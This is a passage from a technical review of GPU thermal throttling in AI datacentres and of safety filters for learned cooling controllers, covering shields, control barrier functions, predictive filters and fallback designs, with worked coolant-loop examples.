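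The stress test doesn't show why the air-cooled GPUs were slower. According to *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026), NVIDIA's older V100 starts to throttle at about 85 °C. If the H100's threshold is similar, none of these GPUs reached it, and extra leakage current under a power cap would more likely explain the gap. The servers also had different CPUs, and the test used only one server for each cooling method, so ordinary differences between chips may account for part of the gap. The lead author works for Johnson Controls, which sells cooling equipment. Above all, the building's water stayed at 20 °C throughout, so the test didn't measure the effect of warm coolant.

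*ClusterBench* (2026), which describes a system for testing whole clusters, adds evidence that the cooling method affects how speed varies with temperature. Hotter air-cooled A100s were slower on a matrix-multiplication test, partly because of thermal throttling. Water-cooled H100s showed a different pattern, although they also reached their power limit and lowered their clocks. Programs that stayed below the power limit didn't cause this slowdown. A test of coolant temperatures therefore needs a demanding workload, because a light one could make warm coolant look harmless.

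### The dispute over causes

Researchers disagree about how often heat causes GPUs to slow down. *Guard* (2026), a paper on finding faulty servers in large training clusters, calls thermal throttling a primary contributor to lost GPU performance. However, it also describes servers that drew 10% to 15% less power than the cluster average and did less work despite normal clock speeds.

Studies of whole jobs attribute more of the slowdown to software. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an account of training on 504 GPUs, cites two studies of larger production clusters. In one, stragglers affected 59% of jobs that used 512 to 1,024 GPUs and delayed completion by about 35% on average. In the other, stragglers affected 42.5% of jobs and wasted 10.4% of GPU hours, mainly because work was divided unevenly and software paused to clear its memory. The second study appears to be *Understanding Stragglers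 in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025), which used records from ByteDance's training cluster between January and May 2024. Neither study's figures show the share due to heat, so they cannot be used to estimate what better cooling would recover.

In *A Physics-Aware Framework for Short-Term GPU Power Forecasting of AI Data Centers*, AlShaikh Saleh, Chawla and colleagues (2026) analysed about 238 days of published 2021 data from the 448 V100 GPUs in the MIT Supercloud, a research cluster. They treated sudden power drops of more than 15% as throttling. These drops tended to follow sustained high utilisation, and GPU temperatures never reached the 80 to 90 °C range of the manufacturer's limits. Many demanding jobs ran close to the 250 W power limit.

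The finding is a reason not to blame every drop in power on heat, but it doesn't show that the drops were throttling. AlShaikh Saleh and colleagues had data on temperature, utilisation, memory and power, but not on clock speed or the reasons for slowdowns. A power limit also tends to hold power near the limit, so it doesn't readily explain a sudden fall of 15%. A job that finishes, saves its progress or waits for data would produce the same pattern. Meta's engineers saw tens of thousands of GPUs change their power draw together for such reasons while training Llama 3.

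Another problem is that the analysis used one-minute intervals, although the cluster recorded GPU data every 100 milliseconds. If a GPU fell to half power for five seconds, its average for that minute would drop by only about 4%, well below the 15% threshold. The analysis would therefore miss many short thermal events and flag longer pauses unrelated to heat.

Accelerators can overheat because of faults that the cooling plant cannot correct. In *Green500* (2026), engineers preparing for an energy-efficiency test ran a standard benchmark 40 times on each server, with and without time to cool between runs. Healthy servers held about 189 trillion operations a second, but others slowed markedly after two or three runs without a break. The vendor traced the problem to defective thermal pads, which carry heat away from parts of the H100, and replaced them. A cooling controller might have responded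 to the same slowdown by chilling the coolant for every server on the loop, which would have used a lot of energy without repairing the fault.

### Telling heat from power limits in practice

NVML's separate signals for thermal and power slowdowns are the best starting point, but a signal read once a minute can miss a short event. Operators should record it alongside clock speed, power and thermal margin, and compare each GPU with others doing the same work. The usual patterns are:

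| Telemetry | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal signal is on, thermal margin is near zero and power is below the cap | Heat | Coolant temperature and flow at the rack |
| Power is at the cap, clock is low and thermal margin is wide | Power cap | Whether someone set the cap on purpose |
| Clocks fall sharply across a whole server and thermal margin is wide | Electrical fault | Power supplies and the power-brake signal |
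| One GPU slows under repeated heavy load, but its neighbours don't | Poor contact between the chip and its cooler | Thermal pads and cold plate |
| Clocks and utilisation are normal, but power and throughput are low | Hidden power limit, or a wait for another GPU | Start time of each operation on every GPU |
| Power and utilisation fall together at a normal temperature | Pause in the job | Job log |

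Go and colleagues saw one power failure in a server make its GPUs run more than four times slower and disrupt the whole training job. Colder coolant would not have helped, because the fault was electrical.

Utilisation alone is a poor guide to which GPU is slow, because a GPU that is waiting to exchange data can still register as busy. Kurzynski and colleagues instead compared when each GPU started the same operation; a GPU that consistently starts last is the straggler.

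When heat and a power cap act together, an operator can test which is limiting a GPU's speed by lowering the coolant temperature a few degrees and keeping the workload the same. A GPU at its temperature limit should recover much of its speed, while one at its power cap should gain only a little, because less power is lost to leakage.

### Reducing the heat instead of adding cooling

A scheduler decides which GPUs do which work and when. It can prevent throttling by reducing the heat the GPUs produce, and it can act much faster than a cooling plant. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters*, which proposes controlling cooling and computing together, puts the time needed to change a GPU's frequency at about 50 milliseconds.

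One method is to give hotter GPUs less work. Go and colleagues grouped hot and cool GPUs into separate pipeline stages and put the cool groups on the early stages, which are typically heavier. This improved efficiency by up to 2%. They then moved some layers from hot groups to cool ones. With Llama 3 70B, the hot groups had 19 layers and the cool ones 21, and efficiency rose by 4%. With the 175-billion-parameter model, giving hot groups 11 layers and cool ones 13 narrowed the temperature gap by 17% but reduced efficiency by 7%.

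The difference arises partly because the slowest stage sets the pace of a pipeline. An extra layer adds 5% to a cool group's work if the group already has 20 layers, but about 8% if it has 12. The cool GPUs probably couldn't run fast enough to make up for the larger increase. A scheduler that aims only for even temperatures can therefore lose more computing time than the throttling did.

Lu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *ETCInfer*, describe a more ambitious scheduler for inference, the work of answering users' requests with a trained model. ETCInfer chooses the room temperature before a job begins, because cooling responds slowly, and then adjusts each GPU's clock speed and microbatch size as the job runs. A learned model forecasts the result of each choice, and a safety layer adjusts actions that might break a temperature or response-time limit. The forecast includes the time left before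 throttling:

time to throttle = heat capacity × thermal margin / (heat produced − heat removed)

Suppose a GPU has a heat capacity of 1,500 joules per degree and is 10 °C below its threshold. If it produces 700 W of heat and the cooling removes 550 W, it will reach the threshold in 1,500 × 10 / 150 = 100 seconds. Cutting its heat to 600 W extends that to 300 seconds. A small reduction in clock speed can achieve this, because part of a chip's power rises with the cube of its frequency, so a 10% slower clock cuts that part by about 27%.

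Lu and colleagues tested ETCInfer in two simulated rooms of H100 servers and on a workstation with four RTX 3090 and four RTX 4090 desktop graphics cards, all air-cooled. The largest energy saving, 33.1%, came from a simulated room with poor airflow. The baseline was an ordinary system in a room at 18 °C. Many data centres already run warmer than that and would probably save less.

The worst overheating occurred on the workstation. During a long summarising task with the air at 48 °C, the ordinary system spent 17.1% of its running time above a temperature threshold, compared with 1.2% for ETCInfer. This measure, called "throttle exposure", records high temperature rather than an actual drop in clock speed. Under ETCInfer, fewer than 0.7% of requests missed their response-time targets.

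The results also allow a comparison with controllers that rely less on learning. Lu and colleagues gave each method the same measurements and permitted actions, and averaged the results over one simulated room and one set of graphics cards:

| Control method | Energy saving | Requests that missed a target | Reduction in time above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold rule | 18.6% | 1.84% | 54.3% |
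| Model-predictive control | 25.4% | 0.92% | 72.8% |
| Cautious model-predictive control with a filter | 27.6% | 0.74% | 78.9% |
| ETCInfer | 31.8% | 0.48% | 89.7% |

Conventional model-predictive control achieved about four-fifths of ETCInfer's energy saving. An operator who wants a controller that engineers can inspect more easily could therefore use it and keep most of the saving.

In another test, the researchers always chose the highest room temperature that the forecast allowed. Compared with ETCInfer's usual choice, this saved only another 2.3% to 2.6% of energy but increased the time above the threshold by more than 65%.

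These results don't transfer directly to liquid-cooled racks, where heat moves through cold plates and a shared CDU. *HeatCache* (2026) proposes a scheduler for servers that each have their own sealed liquid loop. It notes that the liquid settles at a higher temperature in a hot room and under sustained load, leaving the GPUs less thermal margin.

A scheduler of this kind can also make a cooling controller look better than it is. If the controller warms the coolant and the scheduler slows the GPUs to compensate, the logs may show no thermal throttling even though the site is doing less work. Trials should therefore report throughput and response times as well as temperatures and throttling events.

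### Lasting damage from heat

Throttling ends when the chip cools, but high temperatures may also shorten its life. Go and colleagues argue that constant heat ages the rear GPUs in a server faster and makes them more likely to fail. They didn't run the GPUs long enough to test this, and they report no failure rates by temperature.

Lu and colleagues cite earlier work that links higher temperatures to more errors and earlier failures. They name two mechanisms: electromigration, in which current gradually moves metal atoms in the chip's wiring, and fatigue in the joints that hold components together. They also cite research that found warming the room towards 41 °C had little effect on hardware life. Both findings could be right, because a chip's temperature also depends on its workload and cooler.

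Engineers often estimate the effect of temperature on ageing with the Arrhenius equation:

increase in ageing rate = exp[(E / k) × (1 / T₁ − 1 / T₂)]

E is the energy needed to set off the ageing process, k is Boltzmann's constant, and T₁ and T₂ are the lower and higher temperatures in kelvin. With E at 0.7 electronvolts, a value often used for electronics, a rise from 60 to 70 °C roughly doubles the rate of ageing. This figure is only an illustration, because E differs between ageing processes and the equation leaves out fatigue from repeated heating and cooling. A controller that keeps raising and lowering the coolant temperature could strain the joints even if the average temperature looked safe.

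No known public study follows current AI accelerators over several years and compares their failures with their temperatures. Operators could collect this evidence by keeping each GPU's temperature history and matching it to repair records. They would need to record the cause of each repair, since a defective thermal pad can make a chip run hot long before the heat damages anything.

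## What a safety filter can guarantee in theory

A safety filter needs only the state of the plant and the proposed command, so it can enforce limits that were absent from the learned controller's training. Its guarantee depends on how well its designer understood the plant.

An invented coolant loop shows how the main designs work. The coolant must stay at or below 45 °C and is now at 43 °C. In each control step the servers add 1.5 °C and a valve removes up to 2 °C, in proportion to its opening:

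next temperature = temperature + 1.5 − 2 × opening

The opening runs from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). To save energy, the learned controller proposes 0.10. The coolant would then reach 44.3 °C after one step, which is within the limit, and 45.6 °C after two.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the states that obey the limits now from the safe set, the states from which some sequence of available commands can keep the plant within its limits. In this loop, every temperature up to 45 °C is in the safe set because a fully open valve removes more heat than the servers add. With a heavier load, the coolant could be below 45 °C but outside the safe set, because no command could keep it below that limit.

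### Limits on average cost

Reinforcement learning usually treats control as a Markov decision process, in which each action earns a reward and moves the plant to a new state with some probability. A constrained decision process adds a cost, such as the number of degrees above a limit. The controller has to earn as much reward as it can while meeting a condition:

expected total cost ≤ allowed cost

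*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to constrain costs. The designer may give later costs less weight, limit the average cost per step, or require the total to stay below a threshold with a specified probability.

All of these allow single breaches. Suppose the average excess over 100 steps must be at most 0.1 °C. A controller that holds the coolant at 44 °C for 99 steps and lets it reach 55 °C for one step meets the condition exactly. The expected cost is also an average over many runs, so one run can go badly wrong if the others go well. A limit on probability is stricter, but a 99% chance of no breach on any given day still allows three or four days with a breach each year.

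Even the guarantee about averages assumes that training found a policy that meets the condition and that the real plant behaves like the training environment. A common training method, Lagrangian relaxation, adds a penalty to the reward and raises its weight while the policy violates the condition. Su and colleagues class it among the methods that encourage a controller to respect limits but cannot guarantee it. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists the limits in constrained decision processes as soft, and it lists no built-in guarantee for reinforcement learning without a model of the plant.

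Limits on an average are useful where harm builds up slowly, so an operator could use one for annual water consumption or chip ageing. They don't suit a pressure that would burst a hose the first time the plant reached it.

### Shields computed in advance

A shield blocks individual actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute a shield before the controller starts work, from a safety rule and a coarse model of how the plant can respond. The rule is in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, such as "if the valve closes, it stays closed for three seconds".

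One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open inlet valve adds 1 to 2 litres a second, and users draw off up to 1 litre a second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The controller has to learn which water levels use the least heating energy.

The shield stops the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add up to 6 litres. From 93 litres the level can reach 99, but from 94 it could reach 100, which counts as an overflow. When the level is low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4 litres. After the valve closes, the tank can lose 3 litres before the valve may open again, so 4 is the lowest whole number of litres that ensures some water remains.

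Software finds these thresholds by solving a game in which the plant can respond to each action in any way the model allows. It works out the states from which the shield can always avoid a breach, and the shield then permits only actions that keep the plant in those states. The tank game has 602 states, and the software took less than a second to produce the shield.

A shield for the coolant loop would work the same way. Suppose the valve could only be open or closed and had to keep each setting for three steps. Closing it could warm the coolant by 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 °C, so the shield would let the valve close only at 40.5 °C or below. At 43 °C, an open valve would have to stay open.

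Engineers can put the shield before the controller, where it supplies a list of permitted actions, or after it, where it corrects unsafe choices. The second arrangement works with a controller that is already trained. The shield must keep running because the trained policy may still choose unsafe actions.

As long as the plant behaves as the model allows, no choice by the controller can break the rule. The shield also interferes as little as possible, because it blocks an action only if some response in the model could lead to a breach. But the model has to cover everything the plant can do. If the real inflow reached 3 litres a second, the tank would go from 93 litres to 102 in three seconds. In the calculation, any response outside the model counts as a win for the shield, since the shield only has to work in plants that match the model. An operator therefore needs a separate alarm for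 measurements that the model rules out.

A large plant also makes the game harder to solve. Six temperatures, each divided into ten bands, give a million combinations before the model includes any pumps or valves.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the list of safe states with a formula. The designer chooses a quantity, h, that is zero or more when the plant is within its limits and negative when it is not. For the coolant, h can be the remaining margin, 45 minus the temperature. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed the method with cars in mind. For controllers that act in steps, *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020) gives this rule:

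h at the next step ≥ (1 − γ) × h now

The number γ, which is above 0 and at most 1, is the share of the remaining margin that the plant may use in one step. If γ is 0.5, coolant at 43 °C may use half of its 2 °C margin, so it may reach 44 °C:

43 + 1.5 − 2 × opening ≤ 44, so opening ≥ 0.25

The filter raises the proposed 0.10 to 0.25, the nearest opening that satisfies the rule. It would leave a proposal of 0.40 unchanged. If the controller proposes 0.10 at every step, the filter gradually opens the valve further:

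| Coolant now | Margin | Smallest permitted opening | Coolant after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43.00 °C | 2.00 °C | 0.25 | 44.00 °C |
| 44.00 °C | 1.00 °C | 0.50 | 44.50 °C |
| 44.50 °C | 0.50 °C | 0.625 | 44.75 °C |
| 44.75 °C | 0.25 °C | 0.6875 | 44.875 °C |

The valve opening approaches 0.75, where the valve removes as much heat as the servers add. The coolant approaches 45 °C but never passes it, because each step keeps at least half of the remaining margin. After k steps, at least 0.5^k of the original margin is left, so the margin never becomes negative.

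γ determines how early the filter intervenes. If γ is 1, the filter accepts any command that ends the step within the limit, including the proposed 0.10. If γ is 0.1, the coolant may warm by only 0.2 °C, so the valve must open to 0.65. This keeps the coolant further from the limit but uses more energy.

The guarantee holds only if h is a barrier function, which requires every safe state to have at least one available command that satisfies the rule (*Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions*, 2026). The coolant loop meets this condition because the rule never requires an opening above 0.75, and it would still meet it for any load up to 2 °C per step. Programming the rule into a filter doesn't prove that the condition holds, so engineers have to check it against the real limits of their valves and pumps.

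Some developers call a term in the training objective a "barrier function". Su and colleagues class such a term with penalties, because it doesn't guarantee that the trained controller will respect the limit.

### When the valve is too small

Suppose a new job makes the servers add 4 °C per step. The coolant is at 43 °C, and the rule still allows it to reach 44 °C:

43 + 4 − 2 × opening ≤ 44, so opening ≥ 1.5

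No such opening exists. With the valve fully open, the coolant reaches 45 °C in one step and 47 °C in the next.

For plants described by linear equations, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* how to find in advance the states in which a command can satisfy a safety rule within the limits of the actuators, the devices that carry out commands. In the coolant loop under the heavier load, the rule has a solution only at 41 °C or below. Starting at 41 °C isn't enough, because even with the valve fully open the coolant warms to 43 °C, where the next step has no solution. The engineer therefore needs a range of temperatures that the coolant can stay in throughout the surge.

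With a full valve, each step of the surge warms the coolant by 2 °C. The coolant therefore has to start at least 2 °C below the limit for every step that the surge lasts. Under the normal load a full valve cools it by only 0.5 °C per step, so the filter has to begin much earlier:

| Length of surge | Highest safe starting temperature | Notice needed to cool from 43 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 43 °C | None |
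| 2 steps | 41 °C | 4 steps |
| 3 steps | 39 °C | 8 steps |
| 5 steps | 35 °C | 16 steps |

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability does this calculation for more complicated plants. For each starting state, it finds the smallest margin under the best possible control. In a three-step surge, that margin is 0 °C from a start at 39 °C and −4 °C from a start at 43 °C, because the coolant would peak at 49 °C. Wang, Cohen and colleagues report that the numerical method gives the closest approximation to the largest safe set, but suits only systems with few state variables and known equations.

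A scheduler with data on upcoming jobs could give the filter enough warning of a surge. Without that warning, the plant would always have to stay at 39 °C to be ready for a three-step surge. Running 4 °C colder would raise cooling energy by roughly a sixth, based on the 4% per degree that NVIDIA cites for chiller plants. If the surge could last indefinitely, no starting temperature would be low enough.

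The other solution is to let the filter reduce the servers' heat. With the valve fully open, the half-margin rule allows the servers to add 3 °C per step at 43 °C, 2.5 °C at 44 °C, and only 2 °C close to the limit. If the filter can lower the servers' power by up to half, some combination of valve opening and power is permitted at every temperature up to 45 °C, and the guarantee holds again.

Throttling slows computing, so it is the last resort. A scheduler can choose which jobs to slow, whereas the chips' own throttling responds only to chip temperature and may not start until the coolant has passed 45 °C.

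### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter lets a command through only if the plant can still recover afterwards. It relies on a terminal safe set, which *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) defines as a set of states within the limits where a known controller can keep the plant. The version in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) works as follows:

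1. The filter receives a command and uses a model to predict its effect.
2. It looks for a backup plan, which is a sequence of further commands that obeys every limit and brings the plant into the terminal safe set within a fixed number of steps.
3. If it finds one, it applies the command and saves the plan. If the command has no such plan, the filter looks for a nearby command that does.
4. If no command has a new plan, the filter follows the plan it saved earlier. Once the plant reaches the terminal safe set, the known controller can take over.

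In the coolant loop under its normal load, the terminal safe set could be every temperature up to 44 °C, where a fixed valve opening of 0.75 stops further warming. The proposed opening of 0.10 would take the coolant to 44.3 °C, but one step with the valve fully open would then bring it back into the set, at 43.8 °C. If the plan may use that recovery step, the filter passes the 0.10 command unchanged, whereas the half-margin rule raised it to 0.25.

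If the controller proposed a valve opening of 0.10 again, the coolant would reach 45.6 °C. The filter raises the opening to 0.65, so the coolant reaches 44.5 °C, and fully opening the valve could still return it to 44.0 °C. This filter gives the controller more freedom than the half-margin rule does, but it has to search for a plan at every step.

The filter's guarantee comes from its saved plans. If the filter starts with a valid plan and the first step goes as predicted, the rest of the plan is still valid. The filter therefore always has a safe action available, even if it can't find a new plan. This argument holds only if the model is accurate, the terminal safe set is correct and there is a valid plan at the start.

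A good load forecast lets the filter act before a surge. If the forecast covers a three-step surge and the eight steps before it, the filter will find that no safe plan starts with a small valve opening, and it will start cooling early. A wrong forecast can make the filter approve a bad command. For example, if the coolant is at 44.3 °C and the servers unexpectedly add 4 °C, the planned recovery step leaves the coolant at 46.3 °C.

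Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor differences between the model and the plant can make such a filter fail. Once the coolant is above 45 °C, no plan can obey every limit, so an ordinary filter cannot produce a command. Wabersich and Zeilinger add a second calculation that relaxes the limits and searches for a path back to the states where the original filter works. This always produces a command. It would help the coolant recover from a brief surge, but even a fully open valve cannot cool it while the servers are still adding 4 °C per step.

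### Switching to a fallback controller

The Simplex design pairs the learned controller with a fallback controller that engineers have verified. A monitor switches to the fallback before the plant reaches a state from which the fallback could no longer keep it safe.

Wang, Cohen and colleagues describe every safety filter as a combination of a fallback policy, a monitor and a method of intervention. The plant stays safe if it starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe, and if the filter blocks every command that would take the plant out of that set of states. The guarantee covers any learned controller, however complicated, because engineers only have to verify the fallback and the monitor.

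In the coolant loop, the fallback can be a fully open valve, which cools the coolant from any temperature under the normal load. The monitor switches to the fallback whenever the next command would take the coolant above 45 °C. If the learned controller keeps proposing a command of 0.10, the coolant first rises from 43 to 44.3 °C. The next step would reach 45.6 °C, so the fallback runs instead and cools the coolant to 43.8 °C. Another 0.10 would bring it to 45.1 °C, so the fallback runs again and cools it to 43.3 °C, at which point the monitor returns control to the learned controller.

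The valve therefore swings between nearly closed and fully open. Wang, Cohen and colleagues note that switching only at the edge of the safe set interferes least in principle, but can make commands jump back and forth. Correcting a command by the smallest necessary amount gives smoother control. Another remedy is to wait until the coolant has cooled to 42 °C before handing control back to the learned controller, which in this example would then run the plant only about a quarter of the time.

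The fallback has to work from the state in which it takes over. Suppose it opens the valve by only 0.1 per step, starting from 0.10. The coolant would warm by another 3.6 °C before the valve was open far enough to match the load, so the monitor would have to switch at 41.4 °C or below. If the monitor switched at 44.3 °C, the coolant would pass the limit on the fallback's first step.

The building management system in NVIDIA's guide works similarly when it returns to its default strategy, but the guide doesn't show that this strategy can recover from every condition in which it might take over. An engineer has to establish that for each plant, using the actual speeds of its valves and pumps.

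### Why a projected command still needs a fallback

Projection replaces a command with the nearest one in the allowed set, as when a barrier filter raises 0.10 to 0.25. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) find in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* that a projection layer can make violations small but cannot guarantee that none will occur unless it also has a fallback.

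Their evidence comes from a study of electricity networks. The largest voltage violation there was about 1% of the nominal voltage, small beside the operating band of plus or minus 5% but still not zero. That figure says nothing about the size of errors in a cooling plant. The need for a fallback carries over, however, because projection can fail in a cooling plant for several reasons:

- The allowed set may be empty, as it is when the coolant rule requires an opening of 1.5. Software that trims this to 1.0 sends a valid valve position, but the coolant still overheats.
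- The calculation may not finish in time, or may stop at an approximate answer that lies slightly outside the allowed set.
- The filter may have calculated the allowed set from a wrong model or a wrong measurement.

Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues point out that a neural network that imitates the projection produces an output even when the problem has no solution, whereas a conventional solver can report that it failed. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) offers a learned approximation for systems that need fast answers, but the paper's guarantee applies only to the exact calculation.

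The filter therefore needs a clear "no solution" signal that starts a fallback. In the coolant loop, the fallback would open the valve fully and lower the servers' power. The engineers should also define what happens if the filter itself stops responding.

Projection can also affect training. In an energy-storage system that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues discuss, a lower-level controller corrected every command that broke a limit. This left the learning controller with too little information about its mistakes, so the developers added penalties to its reward. The lower-level controller still had to enforce the limits.

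### Sensor errors, delays and wrong models

The coolant example so far is based on perfect measurements. A sensor that reads 1 °C too low would let the coolant approach 46 °C. If engineers know that the error never exceeds 1 °C, they can lower the filter's limit from 45 °C to 44 °C to compensate.

A frozen sensor is worse because no fixed margin can cover it. If the reading stays at 43 °C, the half-margin rule keeps permitting an opening of 0.25, and the coolant warms by 1 °C per step for as long as the fault lasts. The filter therefore needs another sensor or a test for readings that don't respond to commands.

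Delay causes a similar problem. Suppose the valve takes one step to respond and is now open to 0.10. The coolant will reach 44.3 °C before a new command has any effect. A filter that ignores the delay will permit an opening of 0.25, and the coolant will then reach 45.3 °C. A filter that accounts for the delay starts from the predicted 44.3 °C and requires an opening of at least 0.575.

If the delay varies, the filter has to allow for the longest delay. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) addresses plants whose models leave out a delay. The paper's simplest filter requires each command to affect h by the next time step, but a command to a slow valve takes longer than that.

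The temperature can also pass the limit between two measurements. Coolant measured at 44 °C at the start and end of a step may have reached 46 °C in between. *Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC* (2021) calculates how far conditions could change before the next sample and uses a stricter rule to account for that change. This rule keeps the system safe throughout the interval but can be difficult to solve.

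A model of a plant becomes less accurate as the plant ages. If deposits in the heat exchanger reduce the cooling from a fully open valve from 2 to 1.6 °C per step, the half-margin filter will open the valve too little, and the coolant will exceed the limit and settle at 45.75 °C.

Engineers can allow for such errors if they know how large they can be. For a barrier filter on the coolant loop:

extra margin = largest prediction error per step / γ

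If the error is up to 0.3 °C per step and γ is 0.5, the margin needs to be 0.6 °C, so the filter's limit should be 44.4 °C rather than 45 °C. With a γ of 0.1, the margin would have to be 3 °C. A small γ slows the approach to the limit, but it also makes the filter slower to correct a persistent error. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) proves a more general version of this result, which also accounts for how strongly an error affects h.

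Predictive filters need more margin for the later steps of a plan because prediction errors add up. With a coolant limit of 45 °C, an error of 0.3 °C per step and no correction along the way, a plan would have to keep the coolant below 44.7 °C after one step, 44.4 °C after two and 44.1 °C after three. The 2018 predictive filter tightens its limits in this way so that the real plant stays within the original limits with a chosen probability.

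Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues start from a safe set that already respects the limits on both states and commands, which avoids the problem of the oversized valve opening. If disturbances are no larger than the designer assumed, their filter keeps the plant within its limits. It can also steer a plant that starts outside the safe set towards it.

Each of these replies depends on a bound, usually derived from past data. A surge larger than any on record, or a new kind of fault, may exceed it. Su and colleagues therefore warn that a mathematically guaranteed limit may still fail in deployment. The same caution applies to filters that learn their predictions from data, such as a learned linear safety layer or the check on predicted constraint values in Google's BCOOLER controller.

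Wide bounds are safer but restrict the learned controller more. A sensor allowance of 1 °C and a model allowance of 0.6 °C would lower the coolant filter's limit to 43.4 °C, leaving the controller little room to save energy. Better sensors and more frequent calibration can recover some of that room without weakening the guarantee.

### Guarantees relative to a trusted policy

Many data centres have run for years on rule-based control, so their operators know how it behaves even if they lack an accurate model of the plant. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, use such a trusted policy as the standard. Their method bounds the learned controller's cost at every step of every run:

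cost so far ≤ (1 + λ) × trusted policy's cost so far + b × number of steps

The operator chooses λ and b, which limit how much worse the learned controller may perform than the trusted policy. If the trusted policy has a cost of 10 after 100 steps, λ is 0.1 and b is 0.02, the learned controller's cost may not exceed (1 + 0.1) × 10 + 0.02 × 100 = 13. A constrained decision process could allow a much higher cost in one run if lower costs in other runs offset it.

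The method limits how far each command can be from the one the trusted policy would give in the same state. The limit grows when the learned controller has stayed close to the trusted policy and shrinks when it has moved away. The method replaces any proposed command beyond the limit with the nearest permitted one.

The method needs some knowledge of the plant, though not a full model. The designer must know how sharply the costs and the next state can change when the state or the command changes. The trusted policy must also be stable enough that a small disturbance has a limited effect later. Cautious estimates preserve the guarantee but leave the learned controller less freedom, and some loss of performance is unavoidable however long it trains.

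Yang and colleagues give data-centre cooling as a motivating example, but they tested their method on scheduling computing work to reduce carbon emissions. The method never broke the bound in those experiments, whereas ordinary and constrained reinforcement learning sometimes did. The result supports the mathematics but doesn't show that a cooling plant meets its assumptions.

A bound on total cost can also allow the temperature to exceed a limit at a single step. Suppose the cost is the number of degrees above 45 °C at each step, and the trusted policy never exceeds that limit. With b at 0.02, a learned controller that has stayed within the limit for 99 steps could exceed it by 2 °C on the hundredth. Setting b to zero would prevent this, but it would also make the learned controller copy the trusted policy exactly. An operator who wants a firm temperature limit therefore needs a filter that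 checks the temperature directly.

The trusted policy may also fail in conditions it has never been run in. If its only action is to open the valve, the coolant will reach 47 °C when the servers add 4 °C per step. A learned controller that lets the coolant get that hot would still satisfy the bound.

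## What experiments in simulation found

Simulation lets researchers test a safety filter on thousands of commands and count the breaches without damaging equipment. The results depend on the model the filter uses to predict the effect of each command, and on the simulator that takes the place of the plant. Errors in the filter's model usually show up as breaches, but a simulator that misrepresents the plant can hide them.

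### A safety layer learned from records

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, introduced a safety filter that learns its model from data. Data-centre cooling was one of the uses they had in mind. For each quantity with a limit, such as a temperature, the filter assumes a straight-line relationship:

predicted next value = present value + sensitivity × command

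The sensitivity is how much the quantity changes per unit of the command. A small neural network estimates it from the plant's current state, so the estimate can differ between a busy hall and an idle one. If there are several commands, each has its own sensitivity, and the filter adds up their effects.

When the prediction is above the limit, the filter makes the smallest change to the commands that brings it back:

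correction factor = (predicted value − limit) / sum of squared sensitivities

corrected command = proposed command − correction factor × sensitivity

Suppose the filter predicts that the coolant will end up 0.5 °C too hot. Fully opening a closed valve would cool it by 2 °C, and running an idle pump at full speed would cool it by 1 °C, so the sensitivities are −2 and −1. The correction factor is 0.5 / (2² + 1²) = 0.1. The filter therefore opens the valve by a further 0.2 of its range and speeds up the pump by 0.1 of full speed, adjusting the valve more because it has a larger effect. Together these changes lower the coolant temperature by 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 °C.

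The calculation takes almost no time, but it assumes that a single command can satisfy every limit and that no more than one limit needs a correction at a time. The second assumption can easily fail in a cooling plant, because a faster pump lowers the temperature and raises the pressure. If both are close to their limits, the formula corrects for only one and may push the other over its limit.

The formula also predicts no change when every command is zero. That is right for a ball that stops when its velocity is set to zero, but coolant keeps warming when its valve is closed. Engineers would need to add a term for the servers' heat or measure each command relative to the setting that holds the temperature steady.

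### Zero breaches with balls and spaceships

Dalal and colleagues tested the filter on four simulated tasks. In two, the controller set the velocity of a ball that had to follow a moving target, either along a line or inside a cube. In the other two, it fired the engines of a spaceship that had to reach a target without touching the walls. They chose the ball because its motion follows the same type of equation as heat flow, and the spaceship because it has inertia, like water in a pumped loop.

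The researchers ran each task with ten random seeds and held a test episode after every training episode. With the filter, no test episode ended in a breach. For comparison, they trained controllers without the filter, subtracting points for approaching a boundary, and tried six distances at which the penalty could begin. At each distance, a significant share of episodes ended in a breach, and the best distance differed from task to task. In the spaceship tasks, only the controller with the filter learned to reach the target.

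The ball's region was one unit wide. The filter had some room for error because it began to act when the ball was 0.1 units from the edge, and only leaving the region counted as a breach.

The count also leaves out the data collection. To fit the filter's model, the researchers first ran 1,000 episodes of random commands for each task, stopping an episode early if the object hit a boundary. Sending random commands to a working cooling plant would require a fallback controller ready to take over. Dalal and colleagues assume that one exists and switches on at a cautious limit.

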